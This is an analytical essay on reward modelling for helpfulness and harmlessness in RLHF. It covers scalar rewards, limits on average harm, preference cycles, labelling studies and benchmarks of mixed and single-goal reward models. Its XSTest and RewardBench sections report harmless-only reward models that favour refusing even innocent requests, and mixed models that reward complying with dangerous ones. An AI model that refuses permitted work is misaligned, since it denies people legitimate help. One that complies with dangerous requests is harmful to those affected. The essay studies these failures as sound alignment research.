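| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Always Z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
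| X half the time, Z half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The mixture beats Y on average helpfulness and average harmlessness, although half of its answers are fully harmful and the other half are useless. Whether it is the better policy depends on whether the goal applies to the averages or to each answer. Multiplying the two averages favours the mixture, while multiplying each answer's two scores and then averaging the products favours Y.

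A limit on average harm permits the same mixture. If average harmlessness must be at least 0.4, the mixture and always giving Y both qualify, but the mixture is more helpful. The most helpful policy that meets this limit gives X 60% of the time and Z 40% of the time, so most of its answers are fully harmful. Requiring each answer to have a harmlessness of at least 0.4 excludes X and leaves Y as the most helpful answer.

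The average also runs across prompts, so very safe answers about sinks can offset a harmful answer about poisons. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this effect "safety compensation". In its experiments, training under a limit on expected cost did not make a policy any safer once it met the limit, even though it still tended strongly to produce unsafe answers. Training that targeted each prompt-answer pair reduced the number of unsafe pairs.

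*Safe RLHF* (2023) starts from the aim of making every response harmless, notes that this is hard to guarantee, and restates the aim as a limit on expected cost. This may be why Li and colleagues and Paunova describe its limit differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also limits the average, since its penalty applies only when the expected cost exceeds the threshold. The paper argues that enforcing safety on every sample would mean controlling the worst violation across all possible responses, which would make the optimisation brittle. That is a reasonable practical reason to limit the average, but the people who receive X still get a fully harmful answer.

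A single score can express a goal for each answer, but it cannot express most goals for a policy's averages across answers. A policy's expected reward is the average score of its answers, so if answers X and Z have equal scores, every mixture of them has that score too. But if the goal is to maximize the product of average helpfulness and average harmlessness, X and Z can rank equally while a mixture of them ranks above both. No scores for X and Z can reproduce this ranking.

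Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this result. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action; here, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. They show that when a rule ranks policies by their expected totals on several rewards, one scalar reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a linear weighting of those totals. No scalar reward can reproduce a rule that maximises the lowest total, puts the goals in strict order of priority or sets a limit on one total, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

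Their theorem requires the scalar reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy and the reward has to guide it among the rest. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, they find that a suitable scalar reward exists for any stationary, deterministic policy. This weaker result covers "always give Y" but not the 60:40 mixture, because any score that makes the mixture optimal makes "always give X" equally good.

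In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) connect the problem with limits to the independence axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom says that if one option is better than another, mixing each with the same third option should not reverse the preference. They give a small example in which a limit on an average violates the axiom, and X, Y and Z are another. If average harmlessness must be at least 0.4, Y is better than X because only Y meets the limit. But if each is mixed equally with Z, both mixtures meet the limit, and the one containing X is better because its average helpfulness is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the one containing Y.

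Some goals depend on how a policy's answers to different prompts relate to each other. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. In one of its counterexamples, which Bowling and colleagues discuss, a policy is acceptable only if it acts differently in two situations. A similar goal for an assistant would be to treat two equivalent requests alike, by answering both or refusing both. No scores for individual answers can rank both of these policies above the two inconsistent ones, because each pair of policies contains the same four answers and therefore has the same combined reward. Separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores have the same limitation if a formula combines them answer by answer.

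Even a goal set for each answer does not guarantee that every answer meets it. Suppose X, Y and Z start out equally likely, the product is the reward, and the KL penalty has coefficient $\beta = 0.1$. The ideal policy gives Y about 71% of the time but still gives X about 14%. If the reward instead uses the limit of 0.4, with −1 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0 for Z, the probability of X falls to less than one in a million. No finite penalty on harm brings it to zero, because removing the last small chance of X would increase the KL penalty by more than it would raise the expected reward.

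### The dispute over whether scalar reward is enough

The best-known debate over single rewards concerns intelligence in general. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising a scalar reward in a rich environment. A squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger, for example, needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find its stores and social intelligence to mislead thieves. They treat learning with multiple objectives as a special case and argue that solving the general problem will solve it too.

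Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but they argue that vector rewards are more general, because a scalar is a vector with one entry and any method that handles vectors also handles scalars. A vector reduces to a scalar if the rule for combining its entries is fixed and scores each outcome separately, but if the rule is unknown or likely to change, a scalar discards information that the agent will need.

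Silver and colleagues could best reply that a scalar reward need not be a weighted sum. They mention weighted combinations as an example, but they also state that, in principle, any behaviour can be encoded by some reward. A scalar reward for giving Y is easy to write down, so the limits on what linear weights can select do not refute them. They hypothesise that many different rewards would produce intelligence, not that every reward leads to good behaviour. One of their examples is an agent that collects round pebbles and might eventually build a corporation to get more of them.

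Vamplew and colleagues compare that example to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent consumes all available resources to make paperclips. Their best reply is that knowing a suitable scalar reward exists does not help anyone find it. They argue that specifying several rewards is usually easier than designing one that captures every relevant factor, and that people will not specify the trade-off correctly on the first attempt. This reply is about designing and correcting rewards, so it holds even though combining several rewards with a fixed formula is equivalent to using a single score.

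Some of the arguments matter less when the task is to score one finished answer. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar cannot represent a lexicographic order, which uses the less important goal only to break ties. This is true when both scores can take any value on a continuous scale. But an answer is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so all possible answers could in principle form one numbered list, and a single score can express any consistent ranking of such a list. If harmlessness $s$ and helpfulness $h$ both run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the formula $1000s + h$ gives the lexicographic order, because the smallest step in harmlessness is worth 10 points and the whole range of helpfulness is worth 1.

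Silver and colleagues list risk-averse goals among those that a scalar reward can represent, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that, at the usual discount rates, no Markovian reward can express the standard risk-averse functions of another reward's long-run total. They allow an exception for tree-shaped problems, which include writing an answer because each new token leads to a text that no other sequence of tokens produces. A developer who prefers a guaranteed score of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0 can therefore take the square root of every score, so that the guaranteed option scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66.

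The arguments about adjustment and explanation do carry over to reward models. Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent with a single objective can explain a decision only by reporting that the action maximised its reward, while one with several objectives can also report the trade-off it made and what a different trade-off would have produced. They add that an agent could refer a decision to a person when it is unsure which trade-off people want, as when a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A reward model with a separate harm score could refer answers to people in the same way, but it would also need a reliable measure of its own uncertainty.

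Separate objectives also have drawbacks. Smith and colleagues warn that each added objective multiplies the ways objectives can combine, which may make an agent's behaviour harder to predict. Choosing a common scale for the objectives requires the same kind of judgement that a scalar reward builds in from the start.

### Preference cycles

Using a single score assumes that the goals share a common measure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this assumption in the broader claim that rewards can represent all goals. A single score also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if answer D is better than E, and E is better than F, then D is better than F. Two sensible goals can produce choices that break this pattern.

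Suppose answer D scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, E scores 0.6 and 0.5, and F scores 0.3 and 0.8. A rater picks the more helpful of two answers unless the other is safer by at least 0.5. The rater prefers D to E and E to F, because the less helpful answer in each pair is only 0.3 safer. But F is safer than D by 0.6, so the rater prefers F to D.

A single score would have to put D above E, E above F and F above D, which is impossible. Applying a formula to each answer's two scores doesn't help, because the result is still a single score. A rule that takes two answers as input can reproduce the cycle, but it doesn't identify a best answer. In a knockout among the three, F wins if D and E meet first, D wins if E and F meet first, and E wins if D and F meet first.

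Bowling and colleagues hold that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences", while Lambert observes that people's preferences can be intransitive when the choices are complex. Both can be right, because Bowling and colleagues are describing what a goal should look like and Lambert is describing what people do. Pooled labels can also contain cycles even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank three answers D, E, F from best to worst, another third rank them E, F, D, and the rest rank them F, D, E, then two thirds prefer D to E, two thirds prefer E to F, and two thirds prefer F to D.

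With equal numbers of labels for each pair, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score in this case, even if every rater agrees on the cycle. When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the model can contradict the majority on two of the three pairs. Suppose 90% of raters prefer D to E, 60% prefer E to F, and 60% prefer F to D. With 100 labels for each pair, D wins 130 comparisons, F wins 100 and E wins 70, and the fitted scores follow that order. The model then predicts that about 60% of raters will prefer D to F and about 60% will prefer F to E, whereas 60% actually have the opposite preference in each pair.

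## Labelling studies: one overall judgement or two

The questions raters answer affect what a reward model can learn about the trade-off between helpfulness and harm. A rater asked which sink answer is better overall must decide whether the extra help in the full answer is worth the risk of the caustic cleaner. If raters instead judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the developer must make that decision.

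### The comparison in Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF*, a study from Peking University, tested both ways of labelling. Crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. To test a single judgement, the researchers had crowdworkers relabel the answers from the first round of training with one overall preference per pair, and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

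Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.00% of the helpfulness judgements, 66.53% of the safety judgements and 61.65% of the overall judgements. Random choices between two answers would match half the time, so the differences are larger than they look. If every pair were equally hard, these rates would mean a typical rater sides with the majority about 81% of the time on helpfulness, 79% on safety and 74% overall.

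The researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels. They approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but, on average, less than 80% of the overall ones. However, they accepted a batch only if its approval rate reached 90%, so the figure for separate judgements may describe only the batches that passed.

Instructions could explain part of the gap. The team found early on that crowdworkers could struggle to keep the two goals apart, so it wrote a guide to the difference, but the paper describes no similar guide to weighing one goal against the other. The team also kept only the 70 of about 200 candidates whose answers matched the researchers' own at least 90% of the time. An overall question can produce more agreement than it did here. InstructGPT's labelers ranked outputs overall and agreed about 73% of the time, more than these crowdworkers did on either separate question, though the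 prompts and raters were different.

Higher agreement means less noise in each label, which makes the label easier for a reward model to learn but not necessarily a better guide to what an assistant should do. For example, raters told to pick the longer answer would agree almost perfectly.

Some of the disagreement about overall quality may also be worth keeping. Two raters can agree that the full sink answer is more helpful and the partial one less harmful, and still disagree about which one a user should get. Asking separate questions removes this disagreement from the labels and leaves the developer to settle it by choosing a rule for combining them. A developer who let harmlessness decide every pair would get a single label with 66.53% agreement, higher than for the overall verdict, but only because raters would no longer have to weigh helpfulness against harm.

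### Both kinds of label on the same pairs

Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness and harmlessness judgements in different conversations, so their data cannot show how the two relate on a given pair. The dataset described in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) can, because its 166,800 comparisons include separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as overall preferences, for the same pairs. Each answer is also labelled safe or unsafe, and unsafe answers have a harm category and one of three severity levels.

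These conversations are atypical because language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, under instructions to produce harmful questions, and the team picked second answers that differed from the first. GPT-4 also suggested labels and explained them before the annotators decided, so the 83.8% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers is weak evidence of how people would judge without the suggestions.

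In one of the published examples, a user wants to bribe an official. One answer explains how, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The warning was judged both more helpful and less harmful. In another example, both answers give advice on breaking into a government database, and the more helpful one was also more harmful.

The result for the bribery pair depends on what "helpful" means. Ji and colleagues' guidelines put accuracy first and count a refusal that includes safety advice as more helpful than a bare refusal. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to multimodal data, instead tells raters to ignore safety when they score helpfulness and to give an unexplained refusal 0 out of 3. Under those instructions, the explanation of how to bribe someone would probably win on helpfulness, and the two judgements would conflict. How often they disagree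 therefore depends partly on the instructions.

Ji and colleagues do not report how often the two human judgements disagree in their data. The closest figures come from *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness to score answers from a policy not yet trained on preferences. The two models ranked a pair of answers the same way only 26.0% of the time on HH-RLHF and 26.1% on BeaverTails. Unrelated scores would agree half the time, so the two goals do conflict. But a reward model almost always scores one answer higher, however slight the difference, so these disagreements include pairs that no person would bother to distinguish.

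A comparison also doesn't show whether the preferred answer is acceptable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the model judged 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe. The raters had marked the safer answer in each pair, but often both were harmful. Developers therefore also need a separate safe-or-unsafe label. *Safe RLHF* uses this label to set the zero of its cost score at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which a limit on harm requires.

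Ji and colleagues also trained policies on each kind of label. For all three starting models, separate labels gave higher win rates on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With the newest model, for example, the trained policy beat its starting model on harmlessness 92.5% of the time with separate labels and 86.8% with overall ones. But the policies with separate labels were also trained with two scoring models and a limit on harm, while the others used a single reward model, so the labels may not explain the difference. A fairer test would combine the two separate labels into one preference, then train the same kind of reward model on that preference and on the overall labels.

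### The argument for one overall judgement

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, argues that developers should ask for one judgement. It draws on a chapter by the philosopher Ruth Chang.

Two values are incommensurable if no common scale can measure both. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equal. This definition follows the post in assuming that "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only basic relations, though other philosophers have proposed more. Any comparison needs a "covering consideration", which is the respect in which one option is better. For example, cheese is better than chalk with respect to taste, but the number 2 has no taste, so it can't be compared with either in that respect.

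Options can be comparable even when the values behind them have no common scale (are incommensurable). In Chang's example, even if justice and mercy are incommensurable, a state policy of proportional punishment is better with respect to the state's political legitimacy than a meter maid's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket.

The post treats helpfulness and harmfulness in the same way. If an answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harmfulness, you can't tell from those scores whether it is a good answer, because points of one can't be converted into points of the other. Yet refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better for humanity than explaining it. The post concludes that developers should ask raters which answer they prefer with respect to benefiting humanity and train one reward model on those judgements, rather than train a reward model for each value and combine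 the scores to choose between answers. Raters would still consider help and harm, but nobody would have to put the two on one scale. The post accepts that combined scores do well on existing tests such as Anthropic's dataset, but predicts that they will generalise badly to new choices involving trade-offs the designers have not anticipated.

As the post says, the two scores have no common unit, but developers can combine two judgements without one. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses a simple rule as a baseline. If both answers are harmless, the more helpful one wins, and otherwise the less harmful one wins. This rule chooses the refusal in the bomb example and, if raters consider both sink answers safe, the full answer to the sink question. It never adds helpfulness to harmlessness or sets a rate of exchange between them. The rule is crude, because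 a trivial difference in harm between two unsafe answers outweighs any difference in help, but it avoids the mistake the post describes.

A system with separate scores can also vary the trade-off from prompt to prompt, as ArmoRM does. The post's argument therefore works best against using the same trade-off for every prompt, rather than against separate reward models in general.

The proposed question also has problems, because to judge which answer benefits humanity, a rater has to guess who is asking and what they will do with the answer. The bomb example doesn't show this difficulty, because almost any rule would choose the refusal. With a question about picking locks, raters might agree on which answer is more useful and which is more dangerous, but disagree about how to weigh usefulness against danger. The lower agreement on overall preferences in *Safe RLHF* fits this worry, although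 those crowdworkers gave a general preference and did not judge what benefits humanity. The prediction about new choices is testable, but the post offers no experiment.

Still, the post is right that separate labels leave out something that overall verdicts include. Separate labels can establish that the full sink answer is more helpful and the partial one less harmful, but not which of them people would choose. A developer with both kinds of label on the same pairs could take the pairs where the two goals favour different answers and count how often the overall verdict followed each goal. If it followed harmlessness in 90% of the conflicts over severe harm and 40% of those over minor harm, the two kinds of label together would provide evidence against a rule that ignores severity, which neither could provide alone.

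A reader asked in reply to the post whether any major language model's reward model works by "separate evaluation + context-insensitive aggregation". The reader thought that Anthropic fine-tunes on a mixture of specialised training sets and more holistic supervision, which lets the model learn something more flexible than one fixed trade-off. The mixed reward model that Bai and colleagues trained in 2022 partly fits this description. Meta's switching rule for Llama 2 used separate scores but did not trade them off at a fixed rate. The reader added that everyone would like to use benefit to humanity as the goal, but nobody currently has access to it. This objection seems more serious, because raters can only give their opinions about what benefits humanity.

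### Buying one judgement at a time

Asking two questions about every pair doubles the number of labels. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) decide for each pair whether to collect a helpfulness label, a harmlessness label, both or neither. Their method, OGC-DPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

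For each goal $k$, a small estimator predicts the probability $p_k$ that a label would favour the first answer in a pair. The policy also has an implied preference $q$ for the first answer, which rises as training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. A label is expected to change the policy only if $q$ and $p_k$ differ, so the method ranks every possible label by

$$\text{score}_k = |q - p_k| \times \text{novelty}_k$$

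A label has high novelty when it would push the policy in a direction that earlier labels for the same goal have not covered. The method buys the highest-scoring label, lowers the novelty of similar labels for that goal, and repeats until the budget runs out.

Suppose the estimators give the first answer a 0.9 chance of winning on helpfulness and a 0.2 chance on harmlessness. If $q$ is already 0.9, a helpfulness label scores zero, while the harmlessness label has a gap of 0.7 and may be worth collecting. No single $q$ can match both estimates, so the larger gap is always at least half the distance between them, or 0.35 here. Pairs on which the goals conflict therefore tend to score high, although the formula contains no term for conflict.

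This goes against a common practice of removing conflicts from the data. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) found that a larger share of conflicting pairs led to worse combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness. Vu and colleagues reply that only some conflicts are uninformative, and illustrate the difference with pairs of answers from their trained policies. In the table, each gap is the first answer's score minus the second's.

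| The two answers | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gives out what it presents as a politician's address, the other declines | +10.09 | −45.38 | Informative |
| Both refuse to help with a scam, but the first offers lawful help | +16.87 | −6.19 | Informative |
| Two refusals that end in the same words | −0.25 | +2.69 | Uninformative |
| Two bare refusals with different wording | +1.98 | −2.62 | Uninformative |

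The distinction makes sense, but the method has no explicit test for it. In the experiments, reward models produced the labels, using the Bradley–Terry formula to turn a score gap into a choice. For the two bare refusals in the last row, the helpfulness label would favour the first answer 88% of the time and the harmlessness label the second 93% of the time. Accurate estimators would give the first answer probabilities of 0.88 and 0.07, so one of the gaps would have to be at least 0.40. For the address, the minimum is 0.50. Unless it had already collected similar labels, the method could assign a difference in wording almost as high a value as a decision to give out someone's address.

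The scam example is also debatable. Few people would call a refusal more harmful because it offers lawful help, and the harmlessness model scored both answers well within its safe range. The conflict would disappear under the rule that helpfulness decides between harmless answers.

Vu and colleagues tested the method on three policies with 3 to 9 billion parameters, collecting 300 labels in each of six rounds. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, all three policies ended with a higher average of their helpfulness and harmlessness scores than with randomly chosen labels or two earlier selection methods. For Qwen3.5-9B the average was 10.72, compared with 9.37 for random labels, and for Llama-3.2-3B it was 8.71, compared with 8.27. These averages treat a point of helpfulness as equal to a point of harmlessness, but the Qwen policy improved on both. GPT-4o, as a separate judge, preferred the trained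 Qwen policy to its starting point 70.0% of the time, compared with 65.9% after training on random labels. On two datasets with four and five goals, the method led by less than a quarter of a point in average reward, on scores of about 68 to 80.

The team then barred the method from selecting conflicting pairs for labelling, which had made up 50–60% of its selections on PKU-SafeRLHF. Average reward fell for every policy on every dataset. This is good evidence against discarding all conflicts, at least with this way of training. It doesn't establish that the informative conflicts caused the benefit, because no version of the experiment removed only the uninformative ones. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* found the opposite, but it trains a policy for each goal and then merges them, so both results could be correct.

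Reward models rather than people labelled the pairs in these experiments, and the same reward models scored the trained policies. A human rater has to read both answers before judging them on either goal, so a second judgement on the same pair should take less time than a first judgement on a new one. Vu and colleagues count both judgements equally against the labelling budget, but they acknowledge that counting pairs would be more appropriate if one annotation returned all the labels at once.

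## Scoring tests of reward models trained on one goal or both

A developer with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels can train one reward model on both sets or a separate one on each. A scoring test compares these reward models without training a policy. Each model scores two or more answers to the same prompt, one of which raters have already judged best, and the test counts how often that answer gets the highest score. With two answers, random guessing is right half the time.

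### Mixing the data

Bai and colleagues ran an early test of this kind at Anthropic in 2022. They varied the training data from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, and kept every mixture at 42,000 comparisons so that only the proportions changed. The models trained only on helpfulness did much worse on the harmlessness pairs than random guessing, which would get about half of them right, so they must have learned something that favored harmful answers. They had probably learned to score answers higher for doing what the user asks, which is often harmful when the user is trying to provoke the assistant.

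Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons did well on both goals, and the larger models did so over a wider range of mixtures. As the mixture moved away from either single-goal extreme, the large models' average accuracy rose steeply and then stayed almost flat, while the small models' accuracy rose gradually to a clear peak in the middle. A second experiment kept the data the same but gave the harmlessness comparisons more weight in the loss. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

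Mixing training data does not always hurt performance. When the team added OpenAI's summary comparisons to the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, large models did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone. The difficulty seems to come from the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, not from using one score for several tasks.

Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the answer by the matching standard, and that larger models do this better. They also found that a model's internal activations could be used to separate provocative prompts from ordinary requests for help, and that the separation improved with size. But their test data came from the same two collections as their training data, so it was usually clear from the prompt which standard applied. The flat curves are good evidence that larger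 models lose less performance from mixing when the two kinds of prompt are easy to tell apart, but innocent questions that sound alarming are a harder test.

### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared specialists with mixed models in more detail. They started from six language models, three sizes of SmolLM2 (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) and three sizes of GPT-2. They trained a helpful-only, a harmless-only and a mixed reward model from each, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They ran each training setup with three random seeds, producing 54 reward models.

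The table gives accuracy (%) on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. Each model trained on one goal was tested only on comparisons for that goal, while the mixed model was tested on both kinds.

| Starting model | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
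| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 |

The mixed model scores below both specialists in every row. In the SmolLM2 family, its gap to the weaker specialist shrinks from about 6 points to less than 1 as the models grow, which fits the 2022 result. The GPT-2 family shows no such trend, but a problem unrelated to size may have affected GPT-2 large. Its mixed version varied far more between seeds than any other model in the table, and its helpful-only version was weaker than GPT-2 medium's.

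Tanwar and Atanasova then tested all the models on three public benchmarks. RewardBench contains pairs of answers covering chat, reasoning and safety. RewardBench 2 has harder comparisons, and the reward model must pick the best of several answers. They describe RM-Bench the same way. They sorted the benchmarks' tasks into 17 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness.

To measure what mixing loses, they defined retention. Let $H$, $S$ and $M$ be the sets of test items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models get right. Then

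$$\text{retention} = \frac{|M \cap (H \cup S)|}{|H \cup S|}$$

If at least one specialist is right on 80 items and the mixed model is right on 48 of those, retention is 0.60. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It reached 0.96 on one set of ordinary instruction-following pairs but fell to about 0.24 on some sets with deliberately misleading answers. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixing preserves coarse behaviour, such as simple refusals, but loses much of what is more specialised.

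Retention is a strict standard, though, because it credits the specialists with every item that either of them gets right. Suppose one specialist always scores the refusal higher and the other always scores it lower. On every pair, one of them is right, even though neither distinguishes dangerous requests from innocent ones, so the mixed model's retention equals its accuracy. The real specialists come close to this on the harmlessness tasks, where the mixed models' average retention was 0.62 and their average accuracy was 61%. Low retention therefore doesn't necessarily mean that mixing destroyed an ability the specialists had.

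### When to refuse

XSTest, a set of prompts that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, is the best check on this. Some of its prompts deserve a refusal. Others are harmless but contain words that might trigger one, as a question about killing a computer process would. RewardBench turns them into 154 pairs where the refusal should score higher and 250 where the answer should. These are the average accuracies (%) across the six starting models:

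| Training data | Refusal is right | Answer is right | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-only | 98.7 | 5.8 | 52.2 |
| Helpful-only | 11.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 |
| Mixed | 86.1 | 63.9 | 75.0 |

A reward model that always scored refusals higher would get 100% in one column and 0% in the other, an average of 50%. Each single-goal model averages barely more than that, so its high score in one column comes from favouring the same kind of answer almost every time. Only the mixed model has learned much about when to refuse. On a similar pair of tasks in RM-Bench, the harmless-only models average 54.5%, the helpful-only models 50.0% and the mixed models 70.9%.

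The harmless-only models still score higher if all eight harmlessness tasks count equally, at about 71% versus 61% for the mixed models. Five of the eight tasks reward only refusals and two reward only answers, so a model that refuses nearly everything scores well.

The mixed models still have a serious weakness on RewardBench's set of dangerous requests, where they scored the refusal higher only 41.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the harmless-only models. A policy trained on their scores would often be rewarded for complying with such requests. One reason may be that nearly three quarters of the comparisons in HH-RLHF concern helpfulness, but Tanwar and Atanasova tested no other proportions. Accuracy on the dangerous requests also rose sharply with model size, from 15% to 36% to 69% across the three SmolLM2 models. Their accuracy on XSTest's harmless prompts stayed between 66% and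 68%, so the larger models didn't make this gain by favouring refusals everywhere.

More surprisingly, the harmless-only models beat the helpful-only models on the adversarial pairs in LLMBar, a set of helpfulness tests in which the worse answer often looks attractive. The harmless-only models scored between 64% and 74%, and the helpful-only models between 21% and 41%. But the harmless-only models picked the better answer in only 18% of the easy AlpacaEval pairs, which set a strong model's answer against a weak one's. They probably tend to score the less forthcoming answer higher, which happens to be right when the more attractive answer is the worse one. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest instead that harmlessness training makes a model more robust against deceptive answers, but a model with that robustness should also do well on the easy pairs.

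### The comparison that is missing

Tanwar and Atanasova never combine the two single-goal reward models. They don't add the scores, switch between them or set a limit on harm, so their results can't show whether two scores work better than one.

The accuracies of the helpful-only and harmless-only models don't determine how accurate the sum of their scores would be, because the sum also depends on the size of each score gap. Suppose the harmless-only model always scores the refusal 2 points higher than the answer, while the helpful-only model scores the answer higher by 1 point on dangerous prompts and 3 points on innocent ones. On a test split evenly between the two kinds of prompt, each model alone is right half the time. Their sum is always right, because it favours the refusal by 1 point on dangerous prompts and the answer by 1 point on innocent ones. If the helpful-only model's margin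 were 3 points on every prompt, the sum would always favour the answer and still be right only half the time. Adding the two models' existing scores with a few different weights would show which case is closer to the truth, without further training.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) tests a combination of a helpfulness scorer and a harm rule on 3,552 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF where the more helpful answer was also the more harmful one. GPT-4.1 scored each answer's helpfulness with instructions to ignore policy concerns, and the harm rule picked the answer with the less severe harm. The combination gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and severity than choosing between the scorer and the rule at random. However, the rule used the dataset's own severity labels, so it avoided the mistakes about harm that a trained reward model would make. The comparison also didn't include a reward model trained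 on both goals.

### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause of the conflict inside the networks. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given text. For each reward model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the model's own training goal. They then ablated these neurons (set their activations to zero) and repeated the tests.

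Ablating the neurons lowered the harmless-only models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful-only models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons support the goal a model was trained on and suppress the other.

A simpler explanation is that ablation weakens everything the model has learned. The specialists started far above 50% on some tasks and far below it on others, so general damage would lower the high accuracies and raise the low ones. As expected, in both kinds of specialist, average accuracy moved closer to 50% on every RewardBench task with paired answers where it had started more than a point away. On XSTest, for example, the harmless-only models fell from 99% to 71% where refusal was right and rose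 from 6% to 33% where answering was right. The models' scores also moved closer to zero after ablation. The selected neurons matter, since ablating random ones did less damage, but these tests don't show that they specifically suppress the other goal.

The next measure was the overlap between two models' selected neurons, as a share of all the neurons on either list. If two lists of 30 neurons have 20 in common, the overlap is 20 out of 40, or 50%. The helpful-only and harmless-only models overlapped by about 50%. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by about 30%, which is high for chance partly because the selected neurons cluster in the late layers. Some of the overlap above chance may have little to do with either goal, because both models started from the same language model and a neuron that is highly active on any conversation would be on both lists.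 The random lists do not correct for this.

Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons on only one specialist's list never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. So the mixed models depend mostly on neurons that both specialists use heavily.

Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching to test whether the specialists use these neurons in compatible ways. They ran each specialist in turn on a text, copied its activations for the shared neurons into the mixed model and checked whether the mixed model's accuracy rose or fell. A task scored +1 if both specialists shifted accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect.

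| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, for comparison | 0.375 | 0.088 |

An average of −0.5 would result if the two specialists shifted accuracy in opposite directions three quarters of the time and in the same direction otherwise. The conflict is clear on harmlessness tasks, but the average on helpfulness tasks is close to both zero and the random result. The evidence that the shared neurons hold incompatible representations therefore comes mainly from eight tasks about refusing and answering.

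Even there, the opposite effects are not surprising. The specialists make opposite choices on most of these pairs, so the activations that lead to those choices have to differ somewhere. Patching shows where they differ, but it doesn't establish that sharing neurons makes the mixed models less accurate, because a mixed model could use the same neurons differently on dangerous and innocent prompts. A stronger test would be to separate the two goals inside a mixed model and check whether its accuracy improves. Tanwar and Atanasova leave this to future work.

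They also found that the mixed models' score gaps were smaller even when the ranking was right, and they take this as a sign of poorer calibration. But small gaps can be correct, because conflicting labels should pull the two scores together. You can't tell from the size of the gaps alone whether the predicted probabilities are accurate.

These models are all small by current standards. The largest has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Anthropic's largest in 2022, and it lost the least from mixing. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a mixed model with tens of billions of parameters would lose.

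### Rankings on RMB

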